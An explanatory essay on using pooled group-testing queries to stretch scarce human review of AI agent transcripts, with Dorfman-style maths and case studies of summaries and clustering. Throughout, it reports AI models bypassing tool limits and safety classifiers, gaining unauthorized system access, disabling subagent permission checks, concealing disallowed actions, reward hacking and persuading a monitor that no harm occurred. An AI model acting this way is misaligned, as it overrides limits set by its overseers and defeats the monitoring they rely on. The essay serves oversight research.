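# Pooled queries as a way to stretch scarce human oversight of AI

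## What a pooled query is and why human review of AI is scarce

A pooled query is a single question about a whole set of AI outputs, usually "is anything here unsafe?" A correct "no" from a reviewer clears the entire set, so pooled queries might help people who oversee AI systems. The idea is the same as in group testing, a family of methods that began in medicine with blood samples. Group testing finds a few rare items in a large collection by testing items together instead of one at a time.

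Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, each recording one task done by an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Ten transcripts contain unsafe behavior, but nobody knows which ten. At ten minutes each, reading all 10,000 would take one person 1,667 hours, or about a year of work, and all but ten of the readings would find nothing.

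The other ten might contain actions like those described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the company's own model, Claude, during tests and everyday work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far did little real-world harm. Some would also be easy to overlook, since a shortened web address probably takes up one line of a long log.

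The company could instead give the reviewer 20 transcripts at once and ask whether any of them contains unsafe behavior. The chance that all 20 are clean is about 0.999 to the power 20, or 98%, so the right answer is nearly always "no", and that one answer settles all 20 transcripts. About one time in 50 the right answer is "yes", and the reviewer learns only that at least one of the 20 is unsafe. If the company splits the whole collection into 500 such sets, the ten unsafe transcripts can fall in at most ten of them, so the right answer is "no" for at least 490 sets.

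Information theory measures in bits how much a reviewer learns from an answer. If the answer to a question is "yes" with probability q, an error-free answer carries, on average, −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits. For a single transcript, q is 0.001 and the answer carries about 0.011 bits. For a set of 20, q is about 0.02 and the answer carries about 0.14 bits, roughly twelve times as much. Even the pooled answer is mostly predictable, since a fair coin toss carries one bit.

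### Dorfman's proposal

*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, traces group testing to the United States in the 1940s, when the army was conscripting large numbers of men and had to screen them for syphilis. The Wassermann blood test was accurate, but the disease was rare, so nearly every test came back negative. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from many soldiers and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear every man in the group. A positive result would mean that at least one of them had syphilis, and the laboratory would then test each man separately.

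Dorfman also worked out how the number of tests depends on how common the disease is. The method has since been used for much more than syphilis, and interest in it surged during the Covid-19 pandemic because laboratories were short of tests. In AI oversight, the scarce resource is the time of people who can judge what an agent did.

### The vocabulary

An item is one AI output, transcript or action that a reviewer could judge by itself. An item is positive if it contains unsafe behavior and clean otherwise. A pool is a set of items that a reviewer judges together, and it is positive if at least one of its items is. Prevalence, written p, is the share of items that are positive, which is 0.1% in the example. Pool size, written k, is the number of items in a pool, which is 20 in the query above. Aldridge and colleagues, like many mathematicians, use k for the number of positives. Unless qualified,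 "reviewer" means a person. A monitor is an automated system that scores AI outputs for unsafe behavior.

A reviewer's sensitivity is the probability that they flag a positive item or pool, and their specificity is the probability that they pass a clean one. A reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity who reads all 10,000 transcripts one at a time will, on average, catch nine of the ten unsafe transcripts and flag about 100 clean ones. More than nine in ten of the flags are therefore false alarms. Both figures may change when the reviewer judges pools. Dilution is the loss of sensitivity from judging a positive item together with clean ones.

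Dorfman's two-stage pooling is an adaptive design, meaning that later queries depend on earlier answers. The first round determines which items need a second look. A non-adaptive design fixes all the pools in advance, so many reviewers can work at the same time, which matters when a decision is urgent. But without a second round, the answer for one pool can't identify the unsafe item. Each item has to go into several pools, and someone has to infer from the whole pattern of answers which items are unsafe. Aldridge and colleagues treat design (which items go into which pools) and decoding (what the answers imply) as separate problems.

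Their survey draws other distinctions that carry over to AI. Most of the theory concerns exact recovery, which means classifying every item correctly. Approximate recovery allows a few mistakes, and can allow more of one kind than the other. An overseer would presumably accept many false alarms to avoid one missed break-in. The theory also starts from yes-or-no answers, while a human reviewer could say how many items look bad, or how bad the worst one is. Some procedures also require a rough estimate of the number of positives in advance, which a company looking for behavior it has not seen before may not have.

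### How much there is to read, and who reads it

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. To find out whether there were more, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter first flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

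At ten minutes each, the second stage alone would have taken a human reader about 920 working years. Ten minutes is probably too little, because the runs behind the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Models can read at a scale people cannot, but human reviewers are still needed, partly because automated search can fail in ways that nobody notices until a person handles the material for some other reason. Before the big search, Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts. Because of the volume and the wish to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent does the looking. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them, including the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

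Figures for what people read are harder to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the clearest ones, taken from a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the red-teaming group.

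People read 92 transcripts, under 8% of those the model had flagged, and found no clearly concerning misuse. (A transcript can hold many exchanges, so comparing 92 with 133 million would not be fair.) But if Sonnet 5 failed to recognize some kind of dangerous request, reading 92 transcripts it had flagged would not have revealed the failure, and The Next Web mentions no human reading of transcripts the model had passed. Pooled queries might be useful for checking these unread transcripts, since there are a huge number of them and almost all are presumably clean.

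OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's internal agents, with four automated layers before human response: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

People are struggling to review even the cases that reach them. In *Scoop*, a news report for Axios, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behavior produces many incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Independent testers have even less time. Axios'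 *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release.

In these sources, the rate of unsafe behavior depends almost entirely on what one counts. Mills reported that one recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to escape its sandbox (a sealed test environment) in 1.5% of test runs, a rate that would give 150 positives in 10,000 transcripts. Those were adversarial experiments, with tasks that had no solution inside the sandbox. The four break-ins comprised seven runs in all, and seven in 481 million is about one in 70 million. This second figure is crude, because one run can leave several logs and a search can miss cases, but the two rates still differ by a factor of about a million. The 0.1% in the running example lies between them and was chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not measured. Anyone who asks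 a reviewer "is anything here unsafe?" must first decide which of these behaviors count as unsafe.

### What blood pooling takes for granted

Dorfman's scheme rests on four assumptions, and AI oversight may break every one of them.

Testing a mixed blood sample costs about the same whether it came from two men or twenty. A reviewer who must read all 20 transcripts before answering a pooled query, however, saves no reading. Pooling reduces the number of answers, but it saves time only if the reviewer can answer reliably without reading everything.

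A positive must also stay detectable in the mixture. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge that even in blood testing, a large amount of negative blood could dilute the syphilis antigens below the level the test can detect. Pooling transcripts leaves an unsafe line unchanged, but it can strain the reviewer's attention, and they may well miss in the seventeenth transcript of a pool what they would have caught in the same transcript alone.

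Repeating a test or placing an item in several pools helps when errors are independent. But a reviewer who does not realize that a URL shortener can be used to evade a restriction will miss the evasion in every pool, and a colleague with the same training may miss it too. Positives may also occur in clusters, whereas the simplest calculations treat them as scattered at random. For example, all four incidents that Anthropic assessed occurred in tests from a single outside partner, and one of the four consisted of separate runs of the same test against the same target.

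Finally, unlike a blood sample, an AI model might change its behavior because someone is going to test it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them, which leaves evaluators guessing how the same models would behave elsewhere. A transcript can also influence whoever judges it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and found that they would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor that no real harm was occurring. A human reader might be harder to persuade, but one with 19 other transcripts waiting might accept a plausible explanation sooner.

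### What kind of evidence exists

There appears to be no published trial in which people overseeing AI used a group-testing design. Any claim about how well pooling would work for them therefore rests on indirect evidence, some of which is much closer to AI oversight than the rest.

The mathematics is exact only if its assumptions hold, and the four above are the ones in doubt. Medical pooling offers practical experience with real mixtures and laboratory errors, in a setting where the cost assumption roughly holds. Work on batch classification, in which a language model labels many items within one prompt, applies directly to pooled queries when the reviewer is a machine. For human reviewers, the relevant evidence comes from studies of how people search for rare targets and from image moderation, where a person can judge several pictures together. Image moderation is probably the nearest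 human case, but a moderator can take in a picture at a glance, and a transcript, which may record ten hours of an agent's work, takes much longer to review.

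## How rare unsafe behavior must be for pooling to save queries

Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, gave two conditions for pooling to be economical. Positives must be rare enough, and judging a group must be easier than judging its members separately. To calculate how rare they must be, we assume that a question about 32 transcripts takes the same effort as a question about one, and that every answer is correct. Human reviewers will need more effort for larger pools and will make some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the savings.

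### The cost of two-stage pooling

The first stage of Dorfman's design takes one query for a pool of k items, or 1/k of a query per item. If the pool is positive, the second stage takes one more query for each item.

A pool is clean only if all k of its items are clean. If each item is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The pool is therefore positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the expected number of queries per item is

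1/k + 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Reviewing everything singly costs exactly 1 query per item, so pooling saves queries whenever this sum is below 1.

In the running example, 10,000 transcripts make 313 pools of 32, with the last one half full. About 3.15% of the pools, or ten of them, are positive, and judging each transcript in those pools separately takes about 315 more queries. The total is about 628 queries instead of 10,000.

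That figure is an average. If every transcript has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, Dorfman's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 99 queries for the total. If exactly ten transcripts are unsafe, as in the example, they can fall in at most ten pools, so the total cannot exceed 313 + 320 = 633. If all ten are in one full pool, the total is 345. Aldridge and Ellis (2021) make the same point about infections in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*: at a given prevalence, Dorfman's design never needs more tests than the formula predicts because of clustering, and it needs fewer when the clustered cases share a pool.

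Larger pools reduce the number of first-stage queries but raise the number of transcripts that need a second look. In the example, pools of 10 would take about 1,100 queries and pools of 100 about 1,052. When p is small, the chance that a pool is positive is roughly pk, so the number of queries per transcript is roughly 1/k + pk. This sum is smallest when k = 1/√p, which makes the two terms equal and their sum 2√p. For p = 0.1%, this gives a pool size of 31.6 and 0.063 queries per transcript. The exact size matters little, since pools of 20 and pools of 50 would both take about 700 queries.

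In the best two-stage design, the number of queries scales with the square root of the prevalence, so it falls more slowly than the prevalence does. If unsafe behavior becomes 100 times rarer, the design needs a tenth as many queries.

Dorfman tabulated the best pool sizes for prevalences from 1% to 30%, and Aldridge and Ellis extended the calculation down to 0.1%:

| Prevalence | Best pool size | Queries per item | Queries for 10,000 items |
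|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.06 | 628 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 | 1,956 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.43 | 4,262 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.59 | 5,939 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.82 | 8,213 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.99 | 9,903 |

Pooling loses most of its benefit well before unsafe behavior is common enough to eliminate the savings entirely. It saves about four queries in ten when 10% of behavior is unsafe, but fewer than two in ten when 20% is. Even a slight increase in the difficulty of each query could cancel out the smaller saving.

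Pooling saves queries when it uses fewer than one query per item on average. This happens when (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that a pool is clean, exceeds 1/k. For pools of three, p must be below about 30.7%. The limit is 29.3% for pools of two or four, and lower still for larger pools. Pools of two are never the best choice, because pools of three use fewer queries on average at every prevalence.

A single prevalence for a whole collection can hide large differences between groups within it. Dorfman's population, for example, included groups near both ends of the table. Among the first million selectees and volunteers, syphilis prevalence was 1.85% for white men and 24.77% for men of other races. Pools of eight would have saved about 74% of the tests in the first group, while the best pool size for the second would have saved only about 9%.

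### Limits that apply to every design

Dorfman's two-stage pooling wastes some queries. If the reviewer flags a pair of transcripts and then finds one of them clean, the other must be unsafe, but Dorfman's design still uses a query to check it. A design that skips this check can save a few queries at prevalences where Dorfman's cannot save any.

When a reviewer judges a pair and finds it clean, one query settles two items. If the pair is flagged as unsafe, the reviewer then judges one member alone. If that member is clean, the other must be unsafe, so two queries settle both. If it is unsafe, the flag on the pair gives no further information about the other member, which goes back into the queue. Where p is the probability that an item is unsafe, each round takes an average of 2 − (1 − p)² queries and settles an average of 2 − p items. Pooling therefore saves queries when p is below (3 −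 √5)/2, or about 38.2%. When p is 31%, it saves about 10% of them.

No cleverer design can push the limit higher. Aldridge (2019), in *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, credits the proof to Peter Ungar, who published it in 1960. The theorem covers adaptive designs of every kind, but it has conditions:

- Each item is positive independently, with the same probability p.
- Answers are yes or no, and always correct.
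- The design must classify every item correctly.
- The quantity to minimize is the average number of queries.

Fischer, Klasner and Wegener state in *On the Cut-off Point for Combinatorial Group Testing* (1999) that, with more than one item, single testing minimizes the average number of queries if and only if p is at least (3 − √5)/2. The limit differs slightly for someone who knows the exact number of positives and wants to minimize the worst-case number of queries. Riccio and Colbourn proved that single testing is optimal in that setting once positives make up about 36.9% of the items. Pooling does help below one third, and mathematicians conjecture that this is the true limit.

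The limit is much stricter for non-adaptive designs, which fix all the pools in advance. *Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (Aldridge, 2018) assumes that answers are error-free and that each item is positive independently with a constant probability p, which does not shrink as the collection grows. It proves that with fewer queries than items, the chance of misclassifying at least one item stays above some positive floor, however large the collection is. This holds for every p between 0 and 1, including 0.1%.

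The proof relies on what Aldridge calls a totally disguised item, which is one that only appears in pools containing another positive item. All its pools are positive whether or not the item is unsafe, so the answers cannot settle its status and someone has to guess. Aldridge showed that if there are fewer queries than items, at least one item always has a fixed chance of being totally disguised. The theorem does not apply to Dorfman's design, because the second round of that design settles every doubtful item.

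The theorem has almost no practical effect at low prevalence. It shows that the error cannot be made arbitrarily small, but Aldridge cautioned that the error might still be very small. At p = 0.1%, the proof's lower bound on the error is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰.

*Optimal Non-Adaptive Probabilistic Group Testing in General Sparsity Regimes* (Bay, Price and Scarlett, 2020) gives a more informative limit. Testing each item individually is asymptotically optimal among non-adaptive designs once the number of positives exceeds n ln 2 / log₂ n, where n is the number of items. Beyond that limit, any non-adaptive design that saves a fixed fraction of the queries becomes almost certain to make a mistake as n grows. For 10,000 transcripts, the limit is about 520 positives, or 5.2%, far more than the ten in the example. If the prevalence stayed at 0.1%, the collection would need more than 10²⁰⁸ transcripts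 before the positives exceeded the limit.

The formula describes very large collections, so 5% is only a rough guide for 10,000 items. Still, if a company needs all its answers in one round, pooling will probably stop helping at a much lower prevalence than 38%. Pooling can help in more cases if the overseer can tolerate a few misclassified transcripts. Aldridge and colleagues report that non-adaptive designs can then clearly outperform testing items one at a time, especially at low prevalence.

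### The fewest queries any design could need

When positives are rare enough for pooling to help, information theory sets a lower bound on the number of queries needed. The formula for the information in a yes-or-no answer also gives an item's binary entropy, which is the uncertainty about that item before anyone looks at it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this is about 0.0114 bits. The uncertainties of independent items add up, so 10,000 transcripts carry about 114 bits. A yes-or-no answer can remove at most one bit on average, so any design that always classifies every transcript correctly needs at least 114 queries on average.

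Counting the possible sets of unsafe transcripts gives almost the same number when the reviewer knows that exactly ten are unsafe. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten transcripts out of 10,000, and each choice must produce a different pattern of answers. Since 111 yes-or-no queries can produce only 2¹¹¹, or about 2.6 × 10³³, patterns, a design that never fails needs at least 112 queries in the worst case. Accepting some failures barely lowers the requirement. A version of the bound in Aldridge and colleagues' survey shows that the probability of identifying all ten correctly is at most the number of answer patterns divided by the number of possible sets. With 100 queries, that is less than 0.05%.

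Two-stage pooling needs 628 queries in the example, about five and a half times the bound, because most of its answers are too predictable. An answer carries a full bit only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A pool of 32 is positive about 3% of the time, so its answer carries only about 0.2 bits. Each pool would need about 693 transcripts to have an even chance of being positive, and Dorfman's design would then require 693 single reviews for every flagged pool. Designs that split a flagged pool into smaller ones avoid reviewing every transcript in it individually, and Aldridge proved that one of these designs stays within 5% of the bound on average, for any p up to one half.

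At higher prevalence, the bound allows only small savings. Aldridge and Ellis give the example of 25% prevalence, where the bound is 0.81 queries per item, so even an ideal design could save no more than 19% of queries.

The bound assumes yes-or-no answers, like those from a laboratory test on mixed blood, which cannot identify a particular soldier. A reviewer who flags a pool of 32 and also points to the unsafe transcript gives much more than one bit of information, so human reviewers could in principle need fewer than 114 queries.

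### Published rates of unsafe behavior

Rates measured in real use are mostly far below the cut-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports what the company found when it monitored internal use. Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it launched subagents (agents working under it) with permission checks disabled. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). Anthropic's card for another model, Claude Opus 5, gives the same upper limit for attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and attempts to access a service illegitimately.

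Concealment seems to be even rarer. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of that model took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed and then hid what they had done.

Evaluations can produce much higher rates because they often put a model in situations designed to provoke bad behavior. They commonly test for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, the rates were 13.3% with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with the discouraging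 one.

The two-stage formula gives the following pool sizes for these rates. Two of the rates were published only as upper limits, so the calculation uses those limits.

| Behavior | Rate | Best pool size | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed rule-breaking, internal testing | under 0.001% | about 317 | 0.006 |
| Workarounds of safeguards, internal use | under 0.01% | about 100 | 0.02 |
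| Hacking of impossible computer tasks, discouraged | 3.8% | 6 | 0.37 |
| Hacking of impossible computer tasks, neutral prompt | 13.3% | 3 | 0.68 |
| Hacking of impossible coding tasks, discouraged | 20.0% | 3 | 0.82 |
| Hacking of impossible coding tasks, no such prompt | 37.5% | 1 (no pooling) | 1.00 |

The pool sizes and query counts are calculated from measured rates, assuming a perfect reviewer. On these numbers, pooling looks most promising for logs of everyday use, where it could remove about 98% of the queries. It would help little with reward hacking on impossible coding tasks. Human review is probably less necessary there anyway, because any solution that passes the tests must be a hack, and a program can presumably detect it.

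The deployment figures, however, include only the violations that automated monitoring caught, so the true rate is higher if the monitors missed any. They are also rates per completion, while a human reviewer would more likely judge whole transcripts, which can contain dozens of completions. If a transcript had 50 completions and violations occurred independently, a rate of 0.01% per completion would become about 0.5% per transcript, and the best pool size would drop from about 100 to 15. The rate per transcript would rise by less if the violations were clustered in a few transcripts.

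Rates can also change quickly between models. *Overview*, part of the same online summary, reports destructive actions at a rate of 0.8% for Mythos Preview, down from 25% two generations earlier. With the best two-stage design, pooling would have saved about 9% of queries for the older model and about 82% for the newer one. Changing the prompt can also affect the rate, though not always as intended. On the impossible computer tasks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, hacked 24.0% of the time with a neutral prompt and 31.6% with the prompt meant to discourage it. The second figure is just above the rate at which two-stage pooling stops saving queries.

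### What a wrong guess costs

A company has to choose a pool size before it knows the prevalence. Suppose it expects 0.1% and uses pools of 32. If the true prevalence is 1%, more than a quarter of the pools are positive, and 10,000 transcripts take about 3,060 queries, compared with 1,956 for pools of 11. If the true prevalence is 10%, nearly every pool is positive and the total is about 9,970, so pooling saves almost nothing. At worst, every pool is positive, and the company uses about 3% more queries than it would without pooling, because the first stage adds 1/32 of a query per transcript.

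Overestimating the prevalence wastes fewer queries than underestimating it. If the true prevalence is 0.01%, pools of 32 take about 344 queries, while pools of 100 would take 200. That is a large proportional increase, but the company uses only 144 extra queries, compared with about 1,100 when the true prevalence is 1%.

When positives are rare, misjudging their rate by a factor of r in either direction raises the number of queries to about (√r + 1/√r)/2 times the minimum. A fourfold error adds about 25%, and a tenfold error about 74%. Published rates vary so widely that errors of this size are easy to make.

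Malinovsky and Albert (2014), in *A note on the minimax solution for the two-stage group testing problem*, looked for a pool size to use when p is unknown. Their minimax solution, which minimizes the worst-case number of extra queries compared with the best choice for the true p, is a pool of 8. It uses at most about 0.14 extra queries per item. A Bayesian solution, which averages over possible values of p using the standard Jeffreys prior, gives pools of 13.

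Both sizes are too small for AI logs in which unsafe behavior is rare. In the running example, pools of 8 would take about 1,330 queries and pools of 13 about 900. But an overseer often knows at least that the prevalence is below some ceiling, a case Malinovsky and Albert also treat. With a ceiling of 1%, the minimax approach gives pools of 21, which would take about 684 queries in the example, only 9% more than if the overseer knew the exact prevalence and chose the best pool size for it.

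A ceiling that is much too high can also hurt more elaborate designs. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) compares several adaptive designs when p is misspecified. Some of them are nested, meaning that after a positive pool, the next query covers only part of that pool. In rare cases where the assumed ceiling was far above the true prevalence, a design with one fixed pool size could beat the nested design.

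The company can also correct its guess as the answers come in. With pools of 32, about one pool in 32 should be positive if the prevalence is 0.1%, and more than one in four if it is 1%. A few dozen answers would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, and the company could then use smaller pools for the remaining transcripts if the prevalence is higher than it guessed.

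## What a pooled query costs the person who answers it

In the running example, pooling cuts the number of queries from 10,000 to 628, but the reviewer's work falls by the same proportion only if a question about 32 transcripts takes no more work than a question about one. If the reviewer has to read all 32 before answering, pooling may save a much smaller share of time than of queries.

### A model of the reviewer's time

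Suppose every query has a fixed overhead of a minutes, however many items it covers. The reviewer spends this time opening the case, recalling what counts as unsafe and recording a verdict. Reading each item takes another b minutes if the reviewer judges it alone, or b′ minutes if it is in a pool. Judging items one at a time therefore takes a + b minutes each.

In two-stage pooling with pools of k, the fixed time comes to a/k per item and the first reading takes b′. If the pool is positive, the reviewer then judges each of its items singly, which takes another a + b. If every answer is correct, the expected time per item is

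a/k + b′ + (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)(a + b).

If the reviewer reads a pooled item as fully as a single one, b′ equals b, and pooling saves a − a/k − (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)(a + b) minutes per item. This is always less than a, because pooling spreads the fixed time over more items but doesn't reduce the reading time for each. Pooling therefore saves less than a/(a + b) of the original time, however rare unsafe behavior is.

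If, for illustration, a is 2 minutes and b is 8, the total stays at ten minutes per transcript, and pooling with full reading can save at most 20%. The table shows how the total changes with b′ for pools of 32 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

| How the reviewer reads | Reading time per item | Total time per item | Hours for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singly, without pools | 8 min | 10 min | 1,667 |
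| Pools, every transcript in full | 8 min | 8.4 min | 1,396 |
| Pools, half of each transcript | 4 min | 4.4 min | 730 |
| Pools, one-minute summaries | 1 min | 1.4 min | 230 |
| Pools, half-minute summaries | 0.5 min | 0.9 min | 146 |
| Pools, no reading at the first stage | 0 min | 0.4 min | 63 |

If the reviewer reads every transcript in full, pools of 32 save only 16% of review time. But if switching between unrelated tasks slows the reviewer by a little over 20%, to more than 9.6 minutes per pooled transcript, pooling takes longer than single review.

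The best pool size is also smaller here, because smaller pools leave fewer transcripts to judge again. Each of those takes ten minutes, while starting a pool takes two. When p is small, the best size is roughly √(a/(p(a + b))), or about 14 instead of 32. With half-minute summaries, using the smaller pools reduces the total from 146 hours to 130.

Pooling can save a lot of time on short items, even if the reviewer reads every item in full. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds to get started on a command that an agent ran and 5 seconds to read it, the fixed time is 80% of the total, and pools of 32 would cut the time per command from 25 seconds to about 6.4. But the reviewer probably spends much of those 20 seconds working out what the agent was trying to do, and can share that work across a pool only if the commands come from the same task or very similar ones.

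### Pools that share a context

Long transcripts also contain background that many of them may share, such as the instructions, the agent's permissions and the layout of the test environment. Suppose this background takes up five of the eight minutes of reading. In a pool of 32 runs of the same task, the reviewer reads it once, so b′ falls to about 3.2 minutes and the total to 3.5 minutes per transcript, 65% less than single review. The reviewer saves no reading time if the 32 tasks are unrelated. The actual time spent on background probably varies a great deal between tasks.

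A pooled query saves time because the reviewer does not reread material that looks the same across runs. A reviewer who studied the setup once might therefore not notice if one run out of 32 had an internet connection that the others lacked.

Anthropic has also grouped items by context, but to detect harms that only become visible in aggregate. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company checks for misuse of models that can operate a computer. The system usually groups one user's interactions. For example, a single request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

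A click farm does not fit Dorfman's model, in which a pool is positive only if at least one of its items is, because each click may be harmless by itself. A second stage that judged each click separately would then clear them all, so a reviewer can learn more about harms of this kind by reading the items together.

### Reading summaries instead of transcripts

Sumers and colleagues describe a two-step system. A language model first compresses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a structured summary of a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, from which a model writes a report on the user's overall behavior, with a harm rating and citations to representative interactions.

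A person then reads the report. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is close to two-stage pooling, except that a model does most of the first reading and the second stage covers only part of the pool.

A summary of a few hundred tokens takes perhaps a minute to read, so the half-minute in the table would require shorter summaries or a fast reader. Most of the time saved comes from using summaries rather than from pooling them. A reviewer who judged half-minute summaries one at a time, and opened a full transcript only when a summary looked unsafe, would need about 418 hours for 10,000 transcripts instead of 1,667. Pooling the summaries in groups of 32 would reduce this to 146 hours.

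Reports on whole groups could save even more time, but only if the reviewer then judges just some of the transcripts in each positive pool. Suppose a report on 200 transcripts takes five minutes to read. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 18% of such pools are positive. If the reviewer judged all 200 transcripts in every positive pool, the whole collection would take about 308 hours. If the report flagged ten transcripts per positive pool and the reviewer judged only those, it would take about 21 hours, but this is useful only if the unsafe transcript is among the ten.

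Anthropic's staff checked summaries of single interactions against the originals, using both real traffic and deliberate attempts at misuse. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these summaries, and current models may well do better. If 2% of summaries left out something important, a batch of 10,000 transcripts with only ten unsafe ones would have 200 incomplete summaries. The ratings do not show whether omissions are more common in summaries of unsafe transcripts, where they would lower the reviewer's sensitivity.

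The evidence for the group reports is weaker. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable indicators of usage patterns but give no figure. Because reviewers opened the originals only after a report had raised suspicion, they would probably have missed a harmful user whose report looked innocent. The system did flag some harms that its instructions did not explicitly cover, such as attempts to buy explosive precursors.

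### Judging a cluster by its name and a few examples

Clustering tools group similar items so that a person can judge a group without reading most of its members. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its models. For each conversation, a model extracts attributes such as the topic. The system converts the topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups conversations with similar embeddings. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a person can start from "writing assistance" and work down to "assistance writing a dark comedy".

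Other researchers have since applied the method to agents. *TraceDance* (2026) took 20,000 sessions from two agent products, had a model describe each in a short phrase, and sorted the phrases into 20 clusters by domain and another 20 by type of task. An average cluster therefore contained at least 500 sessions. Anyone can read 20 cluster names in a minute, but each name describes only what hundreds of sessions have in common. If one session in a cluster of 500 is unsafe, a reviewer who opens five at random has a 1% chance of opening it.

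Clusters are more useful if unsafe items resemble one another and differ from the rest. Whether they do depends partly on what the tool compares. Actions in raw logs tend to group by project, because agents working on the same software use the same vocabulary. *Hodoscope* (2026) therefore has a model summarize each action in general terms before clustering, so that searches for a function definition in different projects end up in the same cluster. This step made discovery more efficient in its tests.

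*Taxi* (2026) gives five cases from real use in which clustering exposed a failure that task outcomes had not. In one, a cluster of steps fell outside the target the user had set because the agent had widened its investigation without permission. In another, a cluster of failed searches exposed a faulty tool that returned no matches when some existed. The agents often worked around the fault and finished the task, so no individual run looked wrong. These cases are anecdotes from the clustering tool's users, and nobody counted the failures that clustering missed.

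Rare behavior may not form a cluster. An OpenAI tutorial shows developers how to turn records of agent runs into short documents and find recurring patterns in them. Its default minimum cluster size is 24. With that setting, the ten unsafe transcripts in the running example could not form their own cluster, even if all ten were alike.

### Testing many code changes at once

Shared context, summaries and clusters save time because the reviewer reads less of each item. Joint execution avoids this loss of detail by running many items together and observing the result. Software developers use it in continuous integration, where they test each change to a shared program soon after someone submits it.

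Code changes often arrive faster than computers can test them. In batch testing, the system merges several changes and runs the tests once. If the tests pass, all the changes go through. If they fail, the system looks for the change that caused the failure by testing each one separately or by bisection, which repeatedly splits the batch in half. A test suite takes about as long on a program with eight new changes as on a program with one, so b′ should be close to zero.

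Measurements on real hardware support this. In *The Energy Impact of Batch Testing in Continuous Integration*, Oszkó, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed 160 commits (recorded changes) from each of eight Java projects, first testing every commit separately and then testing them in batches of eight. Two of the projects, Lucene and Commons JXPath, had no failures, and batching cut the processor's energy use by 87.8% and 87.4%. If testing a batch of eight uses exactly as much energy as testing one commit, the saving should be 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. Time savings were almost identical to energy savings.

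Batching saved less where failures were common, but still more than theory predicts for independent failures. In Commons SCXML, 36% of commits failed, yet batches of eight saved 57% of the energy. If failures were independent, a design that relied on yes-or-no answers and classified every commit correctly could save at most about 6% of the tests at that failure rate. Failed builds may use less energy, and failures may have come in long runs, which could explain the difference.

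The procedure also misclassified some commits. It tested only the newest commit in each batch, which contains all the earlier ones, so it missed any fault that a later commit in the batch repaired. Oszkó and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the savings. A check on a computer's final state would similarly fail to detect that an agent had copied confidential data if the agent then removed the traces.

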